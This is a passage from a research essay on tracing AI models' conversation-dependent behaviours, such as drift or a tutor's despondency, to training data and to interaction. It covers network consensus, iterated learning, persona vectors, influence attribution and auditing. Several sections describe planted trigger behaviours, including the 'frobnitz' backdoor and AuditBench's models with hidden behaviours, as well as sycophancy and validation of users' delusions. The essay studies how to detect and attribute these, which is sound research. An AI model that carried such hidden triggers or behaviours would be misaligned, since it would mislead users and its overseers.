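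The pattern of contacts also matters sometimes. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) used the same tables to simulate groups of up to 100,000 agents on four kinds of network. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word usually won on every network.

Both exceptions involved GPT-4o. With 10,000 agents, "she" always beat "he" when any two agents could meet, but "he" won 95% of the time when each agent had only four fixed neighbours. The agents' choice probabilities were identical in both cases, so the network must have caused the reversal. The other 40 results suggest that such reversals are rare and that the model's learned tendencies usually determine which word wins.

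A group may also fail to agree. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, ran naming games on networks of 16 Gemini agents. Centralised networks consistently kept more competing names than decentralised ones. Giving the agents a longer memory made the centralised networks settle faster, but into lasting disagreement. This doesn't fit the idea that the agents were recalling an ending in which everyone agrees, although agents using a learned strategy could easily get stuck this way.

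### A model with two states

An invented example shows how learned tendencies can produce a pattern that is almost invisible at first. Suppose that a model is in either an ordinary state or a drifted one, perhaps full of mystical language. At each turn, an ordinary model drifts with probability 0.02, and a drifted one returns to normal with probability 0.005. If it starts in the ordinary state, the chance that it is in the drifted state after n turns is

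drifted share = 0.8 × (1 − 0.975ⁿ)

The 0.8 is the entry probability divided by the sum of the entry and exit probabilities, 0.02/(0.02 + 0.005). When 80% of conversations are in the drifted state, the number entering it each turn equals the number leaving. The 0.975 is 1 minus the same sum and determines how quickly the share approaches 80%.

Now suppose that a different partner, one who keeps changing the subject, raises the exit probability to 0.05.

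| | Exit probability 0.005 | Exit probability 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Drifted after 1 turn | 2% | 2% |
| Drifted after 2 turns | 3.95% | 3.86% |
| Drifted after 50 turns | 57% | 28% |
| Drifted in the long run | 80% | 29% |
| Average length of a drifted spell | 200 turns | 20 turns |

A fresh prompt cannot distinguish these two cases. It always starts the model in the ordinary state, so its reply can show only whether the model enters the drifted one. If a researcher sends m fresh prompts, the probability of any particular sequence of results with k drifted replies is

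0.02ᵏ × 0.98ᵐ⁻ᵏ

The exit probability doesn't appear in this expression, so researchers can't estimate it from fresh prompts, however many they run. They have to start from a drifted history, either by letting a conversation drift or by replaying a saved one, and count how often the next reply is ordinary.

Training may have fixed both of the model's probabilities with the first partner, even if no training example shows a conversation that stays mystical for 200 turns. The 80% comes from applying these two small probabilities repeatedly. A real model is unlikely to be this simple. Its chance of returning to normal might fall as drifted text accumulates in its history, and then even a measurement made early in the drift would be misleading.

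### Chains of learners

Under some conditions, a long interaction reveals only what the participants were already inclined to believe. In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning with Bayesian Agents* (2007), Griffiths and Kalish studied chains in which each learner infers the rules of a language only from the previous learner's examples, then produces examples for the next. They assumed that all learners have the same prior (the probability they give each hypothesis before seeing any examples). Each learner updates this prior by Bayes' rule, then picks a hypothesis at random according to the updated probabilities, called the posterior.

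Let p(h) be the prior probability of hypothesis h, and let p(d | h) be the probability that a learner who holds h produces examples d. If one learner holds h, the probability that the next will hold h′ is

T(h → h′) = Σ p(h′ | d) × p(d | h), summed over all d

Suppose that the learners' hypotheses at some point in the chain are distributed according to the prior. The probability of the examples d is then p(d), the sum of p(h) × p(d | h) over all hypotheses. The probability that the next learner holds h′ is therefore

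Σ p(h′ | d) × p(d) = p(h′)

Once the chain reaches the prior, it stays there. It also reaches the prior from any starting point if every hypothesis can eventually lead to every other and the chain doesn't get stuck in a fixed cycle.

For example, suppose hypothesis A has a prior of 0.8 and hypothesis B has a prior of 0.2. Each learner passes on one message, which fits its own hypothesis with probability 0.9. By Bayes' rule, the chance of moving from B to A is about 0.374 and the chance of moving from A to B is about 0.094. The long-run share of A is 0.374/(0.374 + 0.094), or 80%, even if the first learner was certain of B. This happens only because the learners gradually lose the information that favoured B, although an observer might think they had persuaded one another of A.

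In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) measured GPT-4's priors by using its answers to construct its next prompts, in tasks such as estimating proportions and predicting everyday quantities. The priors resembled those that similar experiments had found in people. Such a prior summarises everything that shaped the model's answers, including the prompt, so researchers can't use it to identify the training examples responsible.

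### Repeated paraphrasing

Repeatedly paraphrasing a text creates a similar chain, since each version becomes the input for the next. According to Ko and Geiping, Wang and colleagues showed in 2025 that these chains settle into stable cycles in which the text alternates between two forms. They attribute this to next-word prediction reinforcing itself. Ko and Geiping also cite a 2026 study in which Tacheny extended the work to prompts that ask a model to negate a text, and found that the wording of the prompt strongly influenced whether the chain settled or kept producing new versions.

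The cycles show that a model's own tendencies can dominate a chain even without a partner that argues or flatters. But they don't match Griffiths and Kalish's result, because a chain that samples from a prior would keep moving among many versions rather than alternate between two. The mismatch is possibly because models tend to write the most probable text, whereas the theorem requires learners to sample from the posterior.

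A learner that always chooses the most probable hypothesis can exaggerate a preference. Suppose that the messages in the two-hypothesis example fit their sender's hypothesis only 70% of the time. After a message that favours B, the posterior probability of A is still about 0.63, so the learner chooses A whichever message it receives. The chain therefore ends up at A every time, although the prior probability of A is only 80%.

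### Where chat models break the assumptions

In an ordinary chat, a model sees the whole conversation, so the opening can still influence it many turns later. Griffiths and Kalish's learners see only the latest examples, and the chain's starting point eventually stops affecting them. The opening's lasting influence in chats may help explain why DeepSeek's standard self-dialogues became spiritual but those that opened with arithmetic did not.

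The speakers may also have different priors, as when Ko and Geiping paired different models, and then the chain can't reveal a single shared prior. Even two copies of one model can behave differently if they have different system prompts, and a human partner brings their own beliefs and habits. *Shaping Shared Languages* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues, 2025) compared artificial languages that developed between people, between language models, and between people and models.

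The theorem also makes a prediction that interaction-dependent behaviours seem to contradict. If a model's first reply were a draw from its prior, the behaviour would be as common at the first turn as at the hundredth. For it to be rare at first, something in the opening must keep the model from replying according to its prior, and that influence must then fade. In the tutor's case, this might be a question about fractions, which strongly suggests an ordinary lesson. But the theorem does not account for the new information that a student's rejections add at every turn.

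### When recall and interaction work together

Recall and interaction compete as explanations when they predict different results, as in a game with reversed payoffs. In many other cases, they explain different parts of the same result. Flint and colleagues found that individual GPT-4o and Qwen agents had almost the same initial preference between "her" and "his", but under identical interaction rules, GPT-4o groups settled on "his" and Qwen groups on "her". Since the rules were the same, this difference shows that what a model has learned can decide the outcome. The interaction can also decide it. When Passaro and colleagues kept GPT-4o's choice probabilities the same and changed the network, the winner changed from "she" to "he".

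The same may be true of the spiritual conversations between copies of Claude. Claude must have learned the vocabulary, and some readiness to use it, in training, but the conversations may drift only if the partner answers each expression of gratitude with a slightly warmer one. Evidence for one cause would not rule out the other, whether an audit found spiritual texts in Claude's training data or changing the partner stopped the drift.

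## Combining training experiments with interactive tests

Retraining can show that part of the data contributed to a behaviour, and replay can show that a particular message did. Neither shows how the two causes depend on each other. The despondent tutor's developer would want to know which part of training made it so sensitive to rejection. To find out, researchers have to vary the training and the conversation together, or calculate how one affects the other.

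### Comparing checkpoints in the same conversations

The simplest experiment of this kind needs no retraining. Developers save checkpoints during training, so they can run the same conversations on checkpoints from before and after each stage and see when the despondency appears. OpenAI tracked its models' mentions of goblins in much the same way, though it could detect those in single replies.

Researchers can standardise the conversations in two ways. They can have every checkpoint continue the same saved history, so any systematic difference in the next reply comes from the weights. They can also have each checkpoint talk to the same simulated student from the beginning, in which case the comparison includes the effects of the checkpoint's own earlier replies as well.

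*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* compares five checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, taken after pretraining, each of two rounds of SFT, preference tuning and RL. The researchers gave each checkpoint 43,960 queries that each required an implicit choice between two of 265 values, such as "trauma responsiveness" and "luxury". A judge model rated how far each reply favoured either value, and the researchers ranked the values from these pairwise comparisons. The ranking changed most during the second round of SFT and preference tuning, and least during RL. The model became safer during SFT, which included explicit safety data, and less safe during preference tuning.

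The model answered each query only once in these tests, so the small effect of RL doesn't show that RL left longer conversations unchanged. In the previous section's two-state example, a training stage that raised only the chance of leaving the drifted state would make drift much rarer in long conversations without changing the replies to fresh prompts.

A comparison of checkpoints can also measure something other than what the researchers intended. Many models' value rankings were closely related to how readily they refused requests, so the researchers built a second test without refusals. In conversations, the likely confounder is whether a checkpoint can hold a conversation at all. Rosser and Lee found that Olmo 3 seldom gave a usable answer as an assistant before fine-tuning, and a model can't become despondent as a tutor if it can't stay in that role.

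Even a clean comparison identifies only the training stage at which a behaviour emerged. The same researchers noticed that Olmo 3 had begun to validate users' psychotic beliefs after preference tuning, and they ranked the preference data by Xiao and Aranguri's activation method. The preferred response complied with the user in the highest-scoring pair and refused in the lowest-scoring pair. The ranking could not explain why the first kind of pair had influenced the model more than the second. The researchers point out that any behaviour has a highest-scoring example, so finding one explains little.

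Researchers have proposed a harder test, in which they predict from the data how training will change the model. They measured how strongly the model's activations on each dataset pointed towards each value, and predicted that the values with the highest averages would rise most. The predictions were generally better than chance. Using 1% of a dataset gave similar predictions to using all of it, which suggests that the influence was spread throughout the data. But much of the success may come from predicting one broad shift towards or away from refusal, and the researchers describe their results as somewhat inconclusive.

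### One direction for data and conversations

Researchers can connect the two kinds of evidence more closely by measuring the same direction in the model's activations in both training examples and conversations. In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, directions that correspond to traits such as sycophancy or "evil". For the tutor, the vector v could be the average activation over its despondent replies minus the average over its calm ones.

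Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, set out how Chen's team scored training data. For an example with prompt x and response y,

score = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

Here a is the activation and y′ is the response the model would have written without the training. Subtracting y′ matters because a model that would have replied despondently anyway learns little from a despondent example. Chen's team showed that these scores could identify fine-tuning data that would give a model the trait, which is the training half of the connection. They also used the vectors to monitor how prompts shifted a model's personality, but they used prompts written in advance, not conversations that developed.

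Concept Influence uses such a vector in the influence formula, replacing the behaviour φ with the model's position along v. An example then scores highly if training on it would move the model towards the trait. An ordinary influence score measures an example's effect on one particular reply, and can favour examples that share the reply's incidental wording. In one of Kowal and colleagues' cases, a reply about violent revenge also mentioned privacy and speech laws, and the ordinary scores favoured training data related to legal terms.

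Kowal and colleagues tested Concept Influence on four fine-tuning datasets in which half the examples were harmless and half contained flaws such as insecure code or bad medical advice. They removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained the model and had a judge rate its "evil" from 0 to 100. Choosing which examples to remove with Concept Influence lowered the rating more reliably than choosing them with ordinary influence scores. A model trained on only a small, highly ranked part of the insecure-code data scored about ten times as high as one trained on all of it, which scored only about 1.

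A method that needs less computation ignores y′ and measures only how far each example's activations lie along v. It sometimes failed when the training data seemed unrelated to the trait, as with mistakes in maths. It did best on a real collection of assistant conversations. Training on the 5% of the data that it ranked safest gave an evil rating of 0.8, compared with 2.3 for the whole dataset. The general ability score was the same for both.

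These experiments also test only the training half, since they don't follow v as a conversation develops. Lu and colleagues tested the conversation half by tracking drift from the assistant persona. In some writing tasks, the drift reversed as the conversation went on.

The tutor's developer could connect the training experiments to the interactive tests by using the same vector, v, in both. She would score the training data with v, replace the responses in the highest-scoring examples, and retrain the tutor. She would then measure how far the original and retrained tutors move along the original v as a student rejects their answers. If the retrained tutor moves less along v and expresses despair less often, v probably links the training data to the behaviour in conversation. If it moves less but expresses despair just as often, v was only correlated with the despair. As a control, she should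 also replace a random set of responses, because a vector can contain components common to many kinds of text, which may make almost any dataset seem to point towards despair.

### Attributing a whole trajectory

Influence scores for a single late reply can miss the examples that made the tutor despondent in the first place. An auditor could avoid this by calculating each example's influence on the whole trajectory. (*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) uses a similar term for something else, tracing an agent's action to earlier messages and tool results in the same transcript.)

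Let τ be a trajectory and S(τ) its behaviour score, for example 1 if the eighth reply is despondent and 0 if it isn't. The expected score J is the average over all the trajectories that the tutor and student might produce:

J = Σ P(τ) × S(τ)

To find how J changes with the weights, we need the slope of P(τ). The slope of any positive quantity is the quantity itself times the slope of its logarithm, so

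∇J = Σ P(τ) × S(τ) × ∇log P(τ)

P(τ) is the product of the probability of the opening history, the tutor's reply probabilities π and the student's message probabilities E. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The opening and the student don't depend on the tutor's weights, so their slopes are zero, and only the tutor's replies remain:

∇J = average over trajectories of S(τ) × [∇log π(a₁ | h₁) + … + ∇log π(aₙ | hₙ)]

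We can now insert this slope into the influence formula. Let Iₜ(z) be training example z's ordinary influence on the log-probability of the tutor's reply at turn t. Then

influence of z on J = average over trajectories of S(τ) × [I₁(z) + … + Iₙ(z)]

In practice, the auditor would run many conversations, score z against every reply, add up the scores within each conversation, and average the totals, weighting each by its conversation's S. Subtracting the average S from each conversation's S beforehand usually makes the estimate less noisy without changing its expected value. It also means calm conversations lower the estimate for an example that made their replies more likely.

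The student's probabilities no longer appear in the formula for the slope, but they still determine which trajectories go into the average, so the result depends on the student. The table takes the tutor's three made-up probabilities of a despondent reply and shows how the chance of a despondent eighth reply changes if training raises one of them by a percentage point.

| Probability raised by one point | Student rejects every reply | Student always says "go on" |
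|---|---|---|
| First turn, or after a neutral message (1%) | +0.08 points | +1 point |
| After a rejected calm reply (10%) | +2.3 points | 0 |
| After a rejected despondent reply (80%) | +0.75 points | 0 |

Examples that taught the tutor to express despair after its first rejection would therefore have a large influence with one student and none with the other, although the tutor and its training data are the same. If the partner is another copy of the tutor, its messages also depend on the weights, so the sum has to include both speakers' replies.

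### Attribution in reinforcement learning

No published study seems to have applied this formula to conversations of many turns, so it is a derivation rather than an established method. The closest work traces what a model learns in RL to individual rollouts. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, began with the same kind of quantity, the expected total reward over a trajectory. They replaced it with a simpler one because total rewards vary widely and the trajectories change with the policy. Their substitute takes actions from a fixed version of the policy and weights each action's log-probability by how much better than average the action was. They also limited each calculation to one round of training.

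A rollout can have effects beyond its own round, because it changes the model that generates later rollouts. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) followed these effects over several rounds. In a simulated lunar landing, some samples that seemed harmful at first proved helpful in the long run. Extending the method to include a sample's effect on which rollouts the model generates later made almost no difference to its accuracy. On two simulated robots, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was about 0.19 and 0.22 with or without this extension. Both correlations are weak, and Liu and colleagues note that later rollouts might matter more in other settings.

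So far, researchers have run only short tests on language models. Liu and colleagues used their scores to make single replies less toxic. In *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026) scored a model's answers to separate reasoning questions and trained it only on the answers with positive scores, which generally raised its accuracy.

A filter can improve training without identifying what caused a particular behaviour. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) therefore planted a behaviour with a known cause, training a small Qwen model to answer prompts containing the made-up word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". The model first trained on ten examples, and RL then gave a bonus to some of the rollouts containing "QZXBT". In an earlier, closely matched experiment, removing the rollouts with the bonus and retraining lowered the rate of "QZXBT" responses by 15 to 35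 percentage points, while removing random rollouts had no effect.

About 40% of the rollouts that the influence scores ranked highest had received the bonus, compared with 9% by chance. But ranking training steps by the size of their gradients, without any reference to the behaviour, did about as well. Both rankings mostly separated the steps that had changed the model from those that hadn't. When Nautiyal scored rollouts one by one, the results varied between training runs, and even between batches of text from the same checkpoint.

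Only the gradient of the word "QZXBT" itself gave a consistent signal, and the rest of a long response tended to obscure it. A conversation of eight replies contains even more irrelevant text. Before trusting trajectory scores for the tutor, an auditor should check that the scores do better than gradient size alone and give similar rankings across several training runs.

### A two-by-two experiment

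Researchers can test the role of suspected examples, however they were identified, by varying both the training data and the conversation in one experiment. Suppose a developer trains one version of the tutor on the original data and another on the same data with the suspected responses replaced. She tests both versions on fresh prompts and in long conversations with the same simulated student, and measures the rate of despondent responses in each case.

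| Training data | Fresh prompts | Long conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2% | 60% |
| Replaced | 2% | 15% |

Replacing the data has no effect on fresh prompts but reduces the behaviour by 45 percentage points in long conversations. A developer who tested only fresh prompts would wrongly conclude that the suspected responses were harmless. A long conversation adds 58 points with the original data and only 13 with the replacement data. Those 13 points must involve something the developer didn't replace.

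Published experiments have come close to this design. In its comparison of Gemini and OLMo, Google DeepMind changed the training data and then measured negative emotion under repeated correction. Graf and colleagues report results for all four combinations of training data and test setting, but they measured the quality of replies rather than a particular behaviour. Adding 10,000 synthetic conversations to Olmo 3 7B's preference data raised its win rate from 42.8% to 43.8% on single prompts and from 37.4% to 39.1% in conversations. The difference between these gains, 1.0 point and 1.7 points, is too small to interpret without repeated training runs. Another model wrote the earlier replies in those conversations, so the test left out the effects of the tested model's own earlier replies.

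More multi-turn training data won't necessarily make a model better in conversations. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) suggests that skill at using tools over several turns may depend less on having multi-turn data than on the quality of the training trajectories.

The invented experiment would also need enough tests and training runs. With 100 tests in each cell, the difference of zero on fresh prompts has a margin of error of about 4 points. The variation between training runs could be much larger. Three of Nautiyal's runs with identical settings produced "QZXBT" in 100%, 40% and 70% of tests. If the tutor's training varies as much, a 45-point gap between two single runs could be due to chance, so the developer should train each version several times.

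### Why the causes have no percentage shares

The percentage of the tutor's despondency attributed to its data depends on whether we change the data or the conversation length first. The rate is 2% with replaced data and fresh prompts and 60% with original data and long conversations, a difference of 58 points. If we lengthen the conversation first, the rate rises by 13 points, and restoring the original data adds the other 45, or 78% of the difference. If we restore the data first, the rate stays at 2% until we lengthen the conversation, so the data accounts for 0% of the difference.

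Both calculations are correct. We could average their results and attribute 39% to the data, but averaging is only a convention for dividing the credit.

The geneticist Richard Lewontin made the general argument in *The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes* (1974), a paper on genes and environments. If two people each lay bricks for a wall, we can count each person's bricks, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't sensibly divide the wall between them. Lewontin also argued that statistical shares apply only to the particular mix of genes and environments in the population studied. Similarly, the effect of replacing the tutor's data depends on its mix of sessions. Replacing the data lowers the overall rate of despondency by 4.5 points if a tenth of sessions are long conversations and the rest are single questions, and by 40.5 points if nine-tenths are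 long conversations.

### When investigators miss the evidence

Investigators can have the right evidence and still draw the wrong conclusion. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each version and made ten guesses about its behaviour. When the agent could only chat with the model, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of investigations.

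One of the hidden behaviours, "Increasing Pep", depends on interaction, because the model becomes much more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. In some investigations, the agents could also read summaries of conversations between the model and Petri, an automated auditing program. These summaries described the growing enthusiasm directly, but the agents mistook it for sycophancy and missed the behaviour. Sycophancy might describe the tone of a late reply, but it leaves out the increase from turn to turn.

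The summaries lowered the overall success rate to 30.9%. Agents that read them tested the model about a third as often as those that could only chat, and half of these agents used their tests to check ideas taken from the summaries. They more often identified a tendency to defer to users (in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17), but they identified a concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, down from 60. The most successful tool, which had another model generate many varied openings for the hidden model to continue, raised the overall success rate to 58%.

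More capable agents, or people, might make fewer of these mistakes, but the agents only had to say what the model did, and explaining why would be harder. Sheshadri and colleagues also note that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge on their own. Someone investigating the tutor could guard against this kind of misreading by writing down what each explanation predicts for the first and eighth replies before seeing any transcripts.

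### Cost and access

The amount of computing these experiments need depends mostly on which training stage is suspected of causing the behaviour. For a given model, it is roughly proportional to the number of training tokens. Fine-tuning on 10,000 dialogues of 1,000 tokens each means processing 10 million tokens. Olmo 3's pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion, or 590,000 times as many. With three training runs for each version of the data, the two-by-two experiment needs six runs. Many research groups could run six rounds of fine-tuning, but very few could repeat pretraining six times. The rest would have to use smaller models and check whether the results carry over.

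Scoring the data takes less compute but can still take days. Kowal and colleagues needed 1,161 seconds to calculate ordinary influence scores for 1,000 examples, not counting the curvature calculation, and 57 seconds with the simplest vector-based method. At those speeds, scoring Tülu 3's 939,343 fine-tuning examples would take about 13 days with influence scores or 15 hours with the vector-based method.

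Outsiders can carry out the whole investigation only on unusually open models. Olmo 3 comes with the datasets and checkpoints for every stage, so anyone with enough computing power can compare checkpoints, score examples and retrain. The RL rollouts are harder to recover if nobody saved them. Nautiyal's training logs held only hashes of the rollouts, short codes that can't be turned back into text, so the study of individual rollouts had to use new ones generated from a saved checkpoint.

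Most commercial developers keep their training data secret. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but the summary describes the main sources and omits individual examples. An auditor might learn from it that the tutor's developer had trained on text from another model, which would suggest where to look, but could not use it to run a search, an influence score or a retraining test. Outsiders can still test the conversation by varying what the user says and, if they can edit the history, by replacing the model's earlier replies. They may therefore learn what starts and sustains a behaviour but be unable to find its source in training.

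### Judging an explanation

The following checklist applies to any explanation of an interaction-dependent behaviour.

| Part of the explanation | Question | Good evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Source | What in training gave the model this tendency? | Changing the suspected data or reward has more effect than a random change of the same size, over several training runs |
| Trigger | What starts the behaviour in a conversation? | Changing that part of the history prevents it in replays |
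| Maintenance | What keeps it going? | Changing that factor ends it in replays that start after the behaviour has begun |
| Successful intervention | Does acting on the explanation reduce the behaviour? | The rate falls in live conversations, other abilities remain intact, and changes that the explanation predicts will fail do fail |
| Prediction on new partners | Does the explanation hold for partners that nobody used to develop it? | Researchers write down the expected rate before the test, and it proves roughly right |

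Researchers could test the explanation by pairing the tutor with a new student who rejects every second answer, starting with the first, and says "go on" after the others. Under the three made-up probabilities, the tutor's eighth reply would have about an 11% chance of being despondent, compared with 31% when the student rejects everything. If the researchers observe 30%, the explanation is wrong or incomplete, however well it fitted the results with the original student. The tutor may be responding to all the rejections so far, not only the latest one.
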